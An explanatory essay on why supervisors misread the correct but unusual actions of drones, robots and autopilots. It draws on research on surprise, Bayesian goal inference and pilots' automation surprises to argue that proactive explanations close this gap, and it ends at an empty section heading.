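# Why observers understand an agent's routine actions but not its unusual ones, and how explanation closes the gap

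## Routine actions, unusual situations and what an observer expects

People who supervise robots, autopilots or software agents mostly watch them work under ordinary conditions, so they learn what the system usually does but have few chances to see how it handles rare situations. In those situations, the system may do the right thing and still look broken. One remedy is for the system to explain itself. Researchers in robotics, aviation and psychology have studied why people misread unusual actions and how explanations can help.

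*Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018), from the research institute SRI International, gives an example involving a team of drones that fight fires and rescue people. A drone with civilians on board does not normally put out fires. In the example, one does so because the fire is blocking the way out for another drone, which has an urgent evacuation to carry out.

Gervasio and colleagues give only the message that the drone would send, but the supervisor's view is easy to infer. The supervisor sees a drone full of passengers turn toward a fire. Every earlier drone with passengers took them to safety, and nothing in this one's movement shows that a second drone is in trouble. The supervisor would naturally guess that the drone has a navigation fault. But the drone has data on the blocked exit and on the priority of the other evacuation, and these explain its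 action.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions, such as a robot, an autopilot or a piece of software. An *observer* is a person who sees or supervises those actions without knowing everything the agent knows. A *routine action* is what the agent does under its usual conditions, and an *unusual situation* is a rare set of conditions that calls for something outside normal operation. The action taken in an unusual situation can still be familiar. Drones in this fleet regularly put out fires, and only the passengers make this case unusual.

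The observer's *mental model* is a working understanding of how the agent behaves and what situation it is in. Researchers use the term loosely. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe it as an internal representation that people build through interaction, shaped by what they already know and expect. They warn that studies often substitute related ideas such as "folk theories", and that interviews, drawings and prediction tests make different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

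*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviews work showing that users infer mental models that fit their experience, even when they have no evidence for the assumptions involved. A supervisor who has watched a hundred evacuations may well believe that drones with passengers never fight fires, which is false but consistent with everything the supervisor has seen.

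*Surprise* is the mismatch an observer notices between the action they expected and the action they saw. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), a study of road traffic, points out that one event can surprise two people to different degrees, and can surprise the same person differently at different times. The drone's action might not surprise the engineer who wrote its rules at all.

Psychologists also distinguish surprise from startle, the reflex and stress response to something sudden and intense. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) define surprise as a response to an unexpected event that conflicts with a person's understanding and is, at least briefly, hard to explain. They put 26 professional pilots through eight simulated flights. A lightning strike in forecast thunderstorms was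 meant to startle without surprising much. A flight display that silently went black was meant to surprise without startling much, and the drone resembles this case. While flying, the pilots also sorted spoken numbers into odd and even. Those who reported more startle answered more slowly, but surprise had no significant association with speed. Gervasio and colleagues want to prevent surprise partly because it distracts people. This result does not support that reason, although Chen and colleagues tested only the first 28 seconds after each event.

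There is stronger evidence for the link between surprise and explanation. Foster and Keane (2013) ran two experiments with short stories and argued that the harder an event is to explain, the more it surprises people. Participants who had to explain an outcome found it less surprising than participants who only answered comprehension questions. However, the participants who explained outcomes worked out the explanations themselves, unlike a supervisor reading a message from a drone.

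### What Gervasio and colleagues claim

In their account, an observer without a detailed understanding of the domain may know the actions of normal operation but not those for rarer situations. (A later patent application, *Autonomous System Action Explanation* (Myers and Gervasio, 2020), repeats the passage with "environment" in place of "domain".) The agent can identify an unusual situation by its frequency, for example when the probability of the conditions behind its action falls below a threshold. It then averts surprise by describing the situation to the user.

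The detection step uses no information about the person watching. Gervasio and colleagues deliberately left it out because a full model of each user's expectations would need to cover goals, plans and past communication. They rely instead on "expectation norms", meaning what any sensible teammate with the same objectives would expect. This approach is much easier to build, but it treats the newcomer and the engineer alike, even though surprise varies from person to person.

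The account is part of a larger scheme that sorts explanations by purpose. Some inform by answering plain questions, such as where the agent is going. Others prepare a person to help, for instance by making a decision when the agent has little confidence in its best option. The drone's message deals with a violated expectation, which Gervasio and colleagues call reconciling. They argue that such a message works best as a *proactive explanation*, which the agent gives without being asked and before the consequences show. A supervisor who hears that a drone is about to divert can still object and send another one.

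The agent decides when to explain an action by checking for *triggers*, conditions that signal the action may surprise someone. Gervasio and colleagues list seven triggers and say the list is not exhaustive.

| Trigger | The observer expects | The observer sees | The explanation supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical deviation | The same action as in similar past cases | A different action, such as a rescue abandoned because of an engine fire | An acknowledgement and the reason |
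| Unusual situation | Normal operation | An atypical action, such as fighting a fire with civilians on board | A description of the situation |
| Limits of human knowledge | An agent with the same information as the observer | A seemingly wrong action, such as an odd route around heavy traffic | The basis for the decision |
| Preference violation | Respect for stated preferences | A breach, such as entering a no-fly zone to escape high winds | An acknowledgement and the reason |
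| Indistinguishable effects | The "obvious" action | Another action that works equally well, such as tackling two fires in the other order | The fact that the options are equivalent |
| Plan deviation | Action according to plan | A change, such as diverting to a newly found group of people | The new plan and the reason |
| Indirect trajectory | Movement toward the goal | Apparent wandering, such as a detour to a supply depot | The plan for reaching the goal |

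Unusual situations are easy to confuse with the limits of human knowledge. In the traffic example, the driver knows that the navigation app looks for the fastest route and lacks only a fact that the app has. In an unusual situation, the observer may lack the rule. A supervisor could see the fire, the passengers and the trapped drone on a map and still be baffled, because nobody had told them that an urgent evacuation overrides the usual ban. A rough test is to imagine giving the observer all of the agent's data. If the action would then make sense, the observer was missing a fact.

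A change of plan is a separate case because it can happen under ordinary conditions. A rescue drone, for example, may divert to newly found people several times a day. An agent can also respond to a rare situation with an action it had planned from the start. When an agent deviates from its plan, the relevant expectation is continuity. Gervasio and colleagues assume that when agent and observer share no explicit plan, people expect the agent to keep moving in the same direction toward the same target.

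One action can set off several triggers. If the drone was already on its way to a landing site, turning toward the fire is a plan deviation. If the supervisor has no information about the other drone, the limits of human knowledge are also a trigger, and if someone entered the ban on firefighting as a preference, the turn violates that preference too. The message that Gervasio and colleagues wrote for the drone covers two gaps, because it states the normal rule and then the circumstance that overrides it. The table prescribes only a description of the situation, which would do little for a supervisor who could already see the situation but didn't know the rule.

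### Surprising actions that are correct, and surprising mistakes

How rare an action is has nothing to do with whether it is right. A probability threshold will flag rare situations whether the agent handles them well or badly, and the observer often cannot tell which by looking.

*Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) describes two smart-home scenarios. In the first, a man tells his household robot to hang the washing on the balcony. The robot does not move, even when he repeats the order, and he starts to wonder whether it is broken. It is working correctly and has not hung the washing because rain is likely within a few hours. In the second, he sends a robot vacuum cleaner to the kitchen and it never arrives, because it is stuck and spinning with a bumper that needs refitting. In both cases, he initially knows only that the robot has not followed his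 order. He can find the vacuum cleaner's fault by looking more closely, but watching the laundry robot would not explain its behavior, because the reason is the weather forecast.

*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) distinguishes between errors from the system's perspective, where the robot departs from its design, and errors from the user's perspective, where it departs from the user's mental model. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) recorded people's reactions to a hospital supply robot and noted that users can experience a failure even when hardware and software are operating correctly. Similarly, the firefighting drone has made an error only from the user's perspective.

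Observers can also mistake a failure for a success. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. In one version, the arm threw away a reusable thermos and left the bottle on the table. Of the participants who saw that mistake, 42% took it for a success, although they knew the task and the bottle was still in plain view. Participants also bet money on whether the robot would succeed next time. On a scale from −5 to 5, confidence in the robot fell by 3.4 points after it fumbled the bottle but barely changed after it threw away the thermos. The comparison across types of failure narrowly missed the study's threshold for strong evidence, so the ranking is tentative. Still, participants seem to have mistaken smooth movement for competence.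 The study had no condition in which a correct action looked wrong, so it cannot show how often people make the drone supervisor's mistake.

The same kind of ambiguity arose in a much simpler setting in *Helping or watching it happen* (Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia, 2026), a study of 17 people filmed playing tic-tac-toe against a humanoid robot. In some games the robot's hand hovered over the board for four or ten seconds, which could look like a malfunction or a pause to think. One player watched the robot fail to pick up its ball and move its empty hand to a square. She then used her own ball to block the line the robot would have completed, as if the move had counted.

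Even developers can misread their own agents. Gervasio and colleagues became interested in explanation because they kept misjudging agents they had built. When an agent suddenly veered away from its destination, their first thought was almost always that something had gone wrong. On inspection, they usually found that the agent had a good reason, such as an unexpected event or a more important task. Displaying the agents' current plans helped somewhat. This account is anecdotal, and they give no count of how often a suspected fault was real.

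People also seem to want different things from an explanation after a mistake than after an unexpected but correct action. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), participants compared short and detailed explanations from a game-playing agent, then imagined a companion robot that had either made a mistake or done something "not wrong, but unexpected". Most preferred the detailed style in both cases, by 46 to 17 for the mistake and 45 to 18 for the unexpected action. They wanted to find and fix the flaw behind a mistake, and to see the situation from the robot's side when its action was unexpected but correct. An observer who cannot tell whether the robot made a mistake does not yet know which kind of explanation to ask for.

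### How much evidence stands behind the proposal

*Explanation to Avert Surprise* is a short workshop paper, and a 2020 review of the field, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, lists it as a conceptual framework. In its only user study, in mid-2017, four participants looked at snapshots of a fictional firefighting and rescue mission and tried to work out what the drones were doing. In the baseline condition, they saw the drones' assignments and the state of all known fires and groups, and could ask basic questions. In the other condition, text pop-ups also explained certain decisions in advance. All four found the pop-ups useful, and one singled out "anything that was counterintuitive or represented a big change".

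These four opinions are favourable, but Gervasio and colleagues report no measure of whether the pop-ups improved anyone's understanding, and they did not test the seven triggers separately. The participants strongly preferred saving people to extinguishing fires. This bears on the drone example, because a drone that carries its passengers toward a fire appears to put the fire first, even though it is clearing the way for another rescue.

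A somewhat larger study has since tested the premise that surprise makes people want an explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 people written scenarios about a kitchen robot. In one, the user asks the robot to load some cups into the dishwasher, and it drives past them to open the dishwasher first, because it cannot open the door with its hands full. Each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). For someone with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation, one more point would raise that chance to about 77%. The participants were all volunteers from academic institutions. Unlike someone supervising a fleet of drones, they had time to think and nothing else to attend to as they read about the robot.

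## How people infer the reasons for an action, and why this fails in rare situations

People usually infer the reasons for an action without noticing that they are doing so. They assume that the person or machine has a goal and is pursuing it sensibly, and they draw on what they know about how familiar events unfold. These habits work well when an agent does routine things, but in a rare situation they can lead a careful observer to conclude that a working agent has broken down.

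### Goals and efficient means

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) that one-year-olds take a "teleological stance", in which they relate an action to its end state and to the constraints of the situation, assuming that actors choose the most efficient means available. Suppose a shape on a screen jumps into the air on its way to another shape. According to Csibra and Gergely's *Teleological understanding of actions*, an infant will see the jump as a way of reaching the other shape only if there is a barrier to jump over. Infants interpret the movements of puppets, robots and plain boxes in the same way, so it is not surprising that adults see purpose in a drone's path.

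An observer who knows two of these elements can often infer the third. They can predict the action from the goal and the situation, or guess the goal from the action and the situation. They can also infer part of the situation from the action and the goal. For example, one-year-olds who see an agent jump on the way to its goal infer that there is a hidden barrier. The supervisor of the firefighting drone similarly needs to infer a hidden obstacle from a strange turn.

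None of these inferences follows from the evidence alone. Csibra and Gergely point out in *'Obsessed with goals'* that reasoning from action to goal and from goal to action both require further assumptions. The movement people expect when they know the goal can also differ from the one that best reveals the goal. Robohub, a robotics website, summarizes work by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa on a robot hand reaching for one of two nearby objects. Someone who already knows the target expects the hand to go straight to it. The straight path may leave the target unclear to someone who doesn't know it, and a path that bends away from the wrong object makes the target clearer.

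To judge efficiency, an observer also needs some knowledge of what the agent can do and how much effort its actions take. Infants who do not yet know the limits of the human body sometimes expect a person to make an impossible movement because it looks like the shortest way. Adults can judge another person's movements partly by imagining making them, but Csibra and Gergely note that this does not work for unfamiliar agents. For example, a supervisor who has never flown anything has little sense of how much energy a loaded drone uses on a detour.

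### Scripts for familiar events

Observers usually do not need to reason about goals, because they have seen similar events before. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) introduced the idea of a *script*, meaning what people know about a mundane situation. They were designing computer programs to understand stories, and the programs needed the background knowledge that storytellers leave out. Bower (1979) gives riding a bus and visiting a dentist as typical examples of scripts. The restaurant script includes standard roles and objects, so a reader who learns that someone ordered a hamburger can fill in the waiter and the menu.

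The supervisor of a rescue fleet probably has an evacuation script: the drone lands, takes people on board, flies to safety and unloads. The script makes each step easy to follow and makes the turn toward the fire stand out, but it doesn't explain the turn, which isn't part of it. Schank and Abelson proposed that people understand novel situations using plans, their term for general knowledge about goals and ways of achieving them. An observer whose script has failed therefore has to ask what the drone could be trying to achieve.

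### Inference from an action to its reason

The search for a reason can be written as a formula, known as Bayes' rule:

P(reason | action) ∝ P(action | reason) × P(reason)

The left side is the probability of a reason once the observer has seen the action. On the right, P(reason) is the *prior*, the probability of the reason beforehand, and P(action | reason) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the action if that reason held. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate reason, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

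Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used this rule in *Action understanding as inverse planning* to model how people infer goals. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it most efficiently. The observer works backwards from the actions to the goal, which Baker and colleagues call *inverse planning*. In their version, both terms on the right depend on the environment, since a wall changes which actions make sense and which goals are possible. The model also allows for some randomness, because even a sensible actor does not always choose the best action.

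In one experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through simple mazes with three marked goals. The animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each goal. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants took the untaken path into account and thought the dot was less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to.

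A model in which the dot pursues a goal fairly efficiently, but occasionally switches to another, matched participants' ratings with a correlation of 0.97. A crude rule, that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved toward, reached 0.96, so most of the 99 animations could not distinguish the two. In the animations that could, the dot's last move fit two goals equally well, and participants used the earlier part of the path to choose between them.

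Another model resembles the drone supervisor more closely. It assumed that the dot had one fixed goal throughout, so it could treat detours only as random noise. Its correlation was 0.82, the lowest of the four models. To fit the detours at all, it had to assume that the dot moved more erratically, and that kind of assumption fits most paths moderately well but none closely. The explanation "the drone is faulty" is much the same, because it can account for almost any odd action but does not predict any particular one very strongly.

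These mazes were much easier to interpret than a rescue mission. The participants saw the whole maze, and the researchers had told them that the dots were intelligent aliens moving toward goals. The researchers also assumed in their models that the dot knew everything about its surroundings, and did not cover cases in which the actor and observer have different information.

### The drone example in numbers

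Suppose the supervisor considers two reasons for the drone's behavior, normal operation with a prior of 0.99 and a fault with a prior of 0.01. All figures in this example are invented. A drone operating normally with passengers on board almost never turns toward a fire, so the likelihood of that turn is 0.0001. A faulty drone might go anywhere, and the supervisor gives it a 0.05 chance of turning toward the fire.

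For normal operation, the product is 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099. For a fault, it is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The total is 0.000599, so the odd turn has raised the supervisor's estimate of the probability of a fault from 1% to 0.0005 / 0.000599, or about 83%.

Now suppose the supervisor also knows that a drone will fight a fire that blocks the exit another drone urgently needs to evacuate. This happens in 1 mission out of 500, so "blocked exit" has a prior of 0.002, and the prior for normal operation falls by the same amount. When it does happen, the drone will very probably turn toward the fire, so the likelihood is 0.9.

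| Possible reason | Prior | Likelihood of the turn | Result if the supervisor does not know about blocked exits | Result if the supervisor knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.99, or 0.988 with "blocked exit" on the list | 0.0001 | 17% | 4% |
| Fault | 0.01 | 0.05 | 83% | 21% |
| Blocked exit | 0.002 | 0.9 | Not considered | 75% |

Both supervisors saw the same turn and reasoned correctly from what they knew. One suspected a fault because the right reason was missing from that supervisor's list of possible reasons, and Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the reasons on the list.

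Knowing that a reason exists is not always enough to infer it. If the supervisor knew about blocked exits but thought they came up in only 1 mission out of 5,000, she would still put the probability of a fault at about 64%. The result also depends on how faulty drones behave. If a faulty drone had only a 0.005 chance of turning toward the fire, a supervisor who had never heard of blocked exits would put the probability of a fault at about 34% and would mostly believe that the turn was an odd wobble in normal operation. That is also wrong, but it is less likely to make anyone recall the drone.

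A cautious supervisor could add "a good reason that I haven't thought of" to the possible explanations. If it had the same prior and likelihood as a fault, each would have a probability of about 46%, and the supervisor would have grounds to check before intervening. The developers described by Gervasio and colleagues, who kept misjudging their own agents, had good cause to give this explanation some weight. But an observer who gives it too much weight will start to excuse real faults.

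### Why more watching does not supply the missing reason

A supervisor would need many missions to learn about rare conditions from experience alone. If a condition arises independently in 1 mission out of 500, the chance of never seeing it in 100 missions is (499/500)^100, or about 82%. It takes 347 missions to have an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about 1,500 to have a 95% chance.

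Rare conditions can still be a regular part of the job when there are many kinds of them. Suppose a fleet can meet 20 different rare conditions, each in 1 mission out of 500. About 1 mission in 25 will involve at least one of them. After 100 missions, a supervisor will, on average, have seen only three or four of the 20 kinds, so the next rare condition they meet will probably be new to them.

Another experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests that seeing a rare case once may not help much either. They showed 23 people a dot that took a detour to its goal, then asked which of two paths it would take from a new starting point. If the detour was a deliberate stop, the dot should make it again. Participants grew more confident that the stop was deliberate as they saw more paths, up to four, pass through the same place from different starting points. Larger detours were more convincing than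 small ones. A supervisor who sees the drone turn toward a fire once in several hundred missions has no such series of paths to compare.

If nobody explains the turn, the supervisor may wrongly conclude that the drone malfunctioned. The next time a drone does the same thing, the supervisor will think a fault more likely, because they now remember an apparent case of one.

Bower notes that people can also learn scripts from others' experience. A supervisor can learn about blocked exits from a colleague or a training course without waiting to encounter one, but this works only for conditions that somebody thought to mention.

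### An unknown fact, rule or priority

An observer can miss the reason for an action because they do not know enough about the situation or about the agent. They may lack a fact, a rule or a priority, and each gap affects the inference differently. In the drone's case, the *fact* is that a fire has blocked the exit for an urgent evacuation. The *rule* is that a drone should clear a blocked exit. The *priority* is that this rule outranks the usual ban on fighting fires with passengers on board.

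A supervisor who lacks only the fact is in the situation shown in the table's last column, which is fairly good. They know what would make a drone behave like this, so they can infer a blocked exit from the turn with 75% confidence, just as an infant infers a hidden barrier from a jump. This works less well when several hidden facts could explain the same action. In the smart-home example, the man whose robot would not hang out the washing also lacked only a fact, the forecast of rain, but a robot that stands still gives far fewer clues than a drone that heads for a particular fire.

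Seeing the blocked exit is little help to an observer who doesn't know the rule. The observer still thinks a working drone would turn toward the fire with a probability of only 0.0001, and so again puts the probability of a fault at 83%. A better map or a live video feed would not change this.

Not knowing which rule takes priority does little harm to the supervisor's inference unless they confidently assume the wrong one. Suppose they can see the blocked exit, know both rules and think either is equally likely to take priority. The likelihood that a working drone would make the turn is then about 0.45, and the probability of a fault drops to about 0.1%. This supervisor understands what the drone is doing, although they may think it is the wrong choice. If they are instead certain that passengers always come first, the likelihood falls back to 0.0001 and the probability of a fault returns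 to 83%, as high as if they didn't know the rule.

### Surprise as difficulty of explaining

The calculation treats confusion as a shortage of good reasons. The experiments on surprise and explanation mentioned earlier give this some support.

In the first of two experiments in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do* (Foster and Keane, 2013), 40 students read nine short stories and rated the outcomes from 1 (not surprised) to 7 (very surprised). Each story had two possible endings. In one story, Rebecca swims at the beach, dries off and notices that her skin has turned either red or turquoise. Outcomes that most people can readily explain, like red skin, received an average rating of 3.92, while those like turquoise skin averaged 5.73. Half of the students had to explain each outcome before rating it, and their ratings averaged 4.40, compared with 5.27 for those who answered simple comprehension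 questions.

A second experiment with 60 students found the same pattern, with a smaller benefit from explaining (5.09 compared with 5.56). It also varied whether the setting was routine for the character, such as a favorite restaurant, or unusual, such as a restaurant she had never visited. This made no measurable difference to surprise, which depended instead on how easily people could explain the outcome.

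The gap between red and turquoise skin is weak evidence on its own, because turquoise skin is also much less probable. A later set of experiments is closer to the drone case, because it added information that pointed toward a reason. In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, Foster and Keane gave 40 students stories such as one in which Louise goes shopping and finds she has lost her wallet. Some students also read that her handbag was open, while others read an irrelevant sentence saying that she looked in it. Clues like the open handbag lowered the average surprise rating from 4.41 to 2.90. For outcomes that were harder to explain, such as an angry employee storming into his boss's office and hugging him, the average fell from 5.42 to 3.58.

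The clue also narrowed the explanations people considered. When they later listed possible explanations, 35% of those who had not read about the open handbag suggested that Louise dropped the wallet before putting it away, while nobody who had read about it did. This narrowing helps when the clue is relevant, but a misleading clue could keep people from considering the right reason.

Foster and Keane also tested misleading clues. In one story, Gary sits in a café in a French village when either his next-door neighbor walks by or a rhino charges through. Participants saw a keyword before the outcome. "Circus" helps to explain the rhino, and "copycat" helps to explain the neighbor, who might have copied Gary's holiday plans. Average surprise was 4.52 with a helpful keyword and 5.37 with an unhelpful one. The difference was largest for outcomes that were normally easy to explain. By analogy,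 a supervisor who has just read a bulletin about a navigation bug may find it harder to interpret the drone's turn correctly.

A separate group of 32 people saw the same stories and keywords but estimated how probable the outcomes were. The keywords had no significant overall effect on these estimates. Foster and Keane take this as evidence that surprise depends on more than low probability. The evidence is fairly thin, because there were only eight stories and the estimates varied with which set of stories a participant read. In earlier research they discuss, people's estimates of an outcome's probability did predict how surprising it was, with a correlation of −0.52.

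The drone figures show how both views could be partly right. The overall chance of seeing the turn on a given mission is 0.000599, or about 1 in 1,700, for the supervisor who does not know about blocked exits, and about 1 in 420 for the supervisor who does. The turn is rare for both, and the larger difference is that only the second supervisor has a good reason for it.

The participants were all students at one Irish university who rated written stories. None of them was supervising anything, and Foster and Keane acknowledge that reading about someone else's surprise is unlikely to make the reader feel the same surprise. The participants also had no option to blame a malfunction. The experiments support the link between surprise and the difficulty of explaining, but they cannot be used to estimate how often supervisors will suspect a fault.

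### New actions that people understand at once

People understand many actions they have never seen before, so understanding can't come only from familiarity. Someone who has never seen a drone swerve around a falling tree will understand the swerve because they can see the tree. The inference account predicts this, since seeing the tree makes it nearly certain that the drone is trying to avoid it, and anyone would expect a drone with that aim to swerve.

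The maze experiments are a simple example of this case. When the dot took a bent path because a wall was in the way, participants did not infer that it had made a deliberate stop, and they did not need experience with this particular dot to understand why it avoided walls. When it took an indirect path with nothing in the way, they looked for a hidden reason and increasingly expected it to pass through the same place again.

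A well-known study of infants seems to show the same thing with a much stranger action. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002), 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself as if she were cold. HealthDay's *Babies know when to use their heads* reports that 69% of the infants copied the head movement when her hands were free, but only 21% did when her hands were occupied. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the blanket explained why she used her head, so infants whose own hands were free had no need to do the same, but that if her hands were free, she must have had some other reason.

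That interpretation is disputed. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes a replication study whose researchers attributed the difference to a distraction during the experiment. If they are right, the infants were not reasoning about the blanket. The adult maze results do not depend on the infant results, and they are the better evidence that a visible constraint can make an unfamiliar action understandable.

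Even then, the observer has to recognize the constraint as a reason. Most people know that walls block movement and that full hands make it hard to press a switch, but few know when a rescue drone is allowed to fight a fire while carrying passengers.

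## What pilots understood of their autopilots in normal and abnormal flight

Airline pilots are a good group for testing these ideas because much of their job is supervising machines. In a highly automated airliner, computers do most of the flying while the crew give instructions, watch the results and take over when necessary. Pilots also have far more training than most people who supervise robots or software, so gaps in their understanding are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity.

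Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300. Its flight management system can fly a whole route the pilots have typed in, or just hold a speed, heading or altitude. Each way of controlling the aircraft is a *mode*. The system sometimes changes mode without any command from the pilots, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

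Sarter and Woods first asked pilots to describe times when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where it should have begun to descend, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet per minute to return to its planned path.

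Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term *automation surprise* for cases where the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. They found the risk greatest when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the crew's mental model has gaps, and the displays give little feedback on the system's actions. Crews usually notice the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, which may leave them little time to recover.

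To avoid these surprises, pilots need *mode awareness*, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

For their main experiment, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer took notes and introduced failures. Some tests required the pilot to perform a task, and others were questions the experimenters asked during quiet parts of the flight.

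Fewer than six of the 20 pilots (30%) had difficulty with standard tasks such as changing the route, setting up a holding pattern or preparing an instrument landing. More than 14 (70%) showed deficiencies on seven other tests.

| Test | Type of situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | Abnormal | 4 of 20 disconnected the automatic throttles at once |
| Switch off the automatic approach mode close to landing | Abnormal | 3 knew all three methods, 7 knew none |
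| Give the consequences of losing the glideslope signal | Abnormal | 54% were right for higher altitudes, 15% for below 1,500 feet |
| Predict the mode indications during takeoff | Normal | 5 named both of the important ones |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | Normal | 5 knew the altitude |
| Explain how the system controls speed in two types of descent | Normal | 9 knew for one type, 8 for the other |
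| Say where each type of descent ends | Normal | 12 knew for one type, 9 for the other |

The results for the two types of descent fit the 70% figure only if Sarter and Woods counted everyone who got either type wrong. The approach test was also strict, since 13 pilots knew at least one method that worked. Still, six pilots thought pressing the mode's button again would switch it off, when it would have done nothing. If air traffic control had told them to turn away from another aircraft, they would have lost time finding this out.

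### The aborted takeoff

Just before takeoff, each pilot explained how they would abort it at 40 knots. At that speed, a pilot who pulls the throttle levers back must also disconnect the automatic throttles (autothrottle), or the levers will move forward again to takeoff power. From 64 knots, the levers stay wherever the pilot puts them.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engine thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the experimenters asked directly about the autothrottle, three pilots realized they had missed something, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Of the four who disconnected it at once, one thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. Only three pilots gave the right answer and knew the reason for it.

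On a real runway, a pilot who forgot this step would feel the engines power up while trying to stop, and could easily suspect a fault. But the autothrottle would be doing what it does at that speed on every takeoff, and only the pilot's goal would have changed. Pilots have no reason to notice this behavior on a normal takeoff, because they want the power.

### The lost glideslope signal

The glideslope is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. At about 3,000 feet on the final approach, the experimenters cut off its signal. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the pilot's main display, but the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. (The experimenters did not time this precisely.)

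Once the pilots had noticed, 54% could explain the consequences of losing the signal at that height. Only 15% knew that losing it below 1,500 feet would disconnect both autopilots. Sarter and Woods do not say how many pilots answered, but the percentages fit a group of 13 and not 20.

This failure is the reverse of the drone example, because the aircraft kept descending smoothly after losing its guidance. An observer who checks on an agent only when it behaves oddly would miss the failure.

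### Knowledge that pilots had but could not use

Sarter and Woods had seen a related problem while watching ten crews train for the same aircraft. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during takeoff, then have trouble applying this to an aborted takeoff. Psychologists call this *inert knowledge*, facts a person can recite but does not use when they matter. In terms of Bayes' rule, the pilot has the right reason in memory but does not include it among the possible reasons.

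On the takeoff question in the simulator, 13 of the 20 pilots failed because they did not understand how the autothrottle works during takeoff. Three others failed because of inert knowledge, meaning they understood the rule but did not apply it. A short reminder might have been enough for those three, but the other 13 needed someone to explain the rule.

Routine flying does little to expose either problem. Pilots can rely on a few familiar methods and switch to simpler controls when things get complicated, so they rarely need the parts of the system they don't understand. Even when a situation arises that could reveal a gap, the displays may not show what the automation did clearly enough for the pilot to learn from it.

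As a result, pilots may not know that the gaps exist. After the flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that many pilots are overconfident, because the simulator revealed more problems, and more serious ones, than surveys had suggested. In an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots by Earl Wiener, only about 20% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that there were modes and features they didn't understand. The comparison is loose, since the pilots and aircraft were different. But if Sarter and Woods are right, asking people whether they understand an agent is a poor way to measure their understanding.

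### What experience improved

Experience made a major difference on only three of the tests. All six trainees had difficulty using the computer to follow a certain course away from a radio beacon, as did half of the experienced pilots. None of the trainees could say what the system does if the pilot selects too steep a climb, while nine of the 14 experienced pilots could. Five trainees could not describe how to program a partial descent to avoid other traffic, but the experienced pilots had no trouble doing this.

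Experienced pilots were also better at operating the system. Five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to activate the mode that would use it, nine times in total. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this, once each. Experienced pilots also adapted their methods to the situation. To follow the course at low altitude, 13 of them chose a quick method that let them keep looking up, while five of the trainees preferred to program the computer.

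Experience made a major difference on some tests, but not on any of the seven in the table. This makes sense for the aborted takeoff, which pilots rarely practice on the line, but is more surprising for the mode indications during takeoff, which are displayed on every flight.

### How far these results can be trusted

The study was small and its 20 pilots were volunteers. A difference between 14 experienced pilots and six trainees can easily be due to chance. Many of the results also come from spoken answers. Nobody aborted a takeoff, so some of the 16 pilots might have reacted correctly if they had felt the levers move.

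Sarter and Woods designed the flight around difficulties that pilots had already reported or shown in training. This was a sensible way to study those difficulties, but it means the failure rates do not measure how much of the whole system pilots misunderstand.

The results also do not divide neatly into normal and abnormal flight. Four of the seven tests in the table concern normal phases of flight, although pilots in the United States rarely use one of the two types of descent. In those four tests, pilots had to predict or explain what the system does, while in the standard tasks they had to operate it. Part of the gap therefore arises because people can use an agent every day without learning to predict what it will do.

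Lay observers would probably do worse than these pilots, who had formal training and had to pass a four-hour simulator check before flying the aircraft. But the pilots also had more to learn than someone watching a simple robot.

### Later evidence from aircraft

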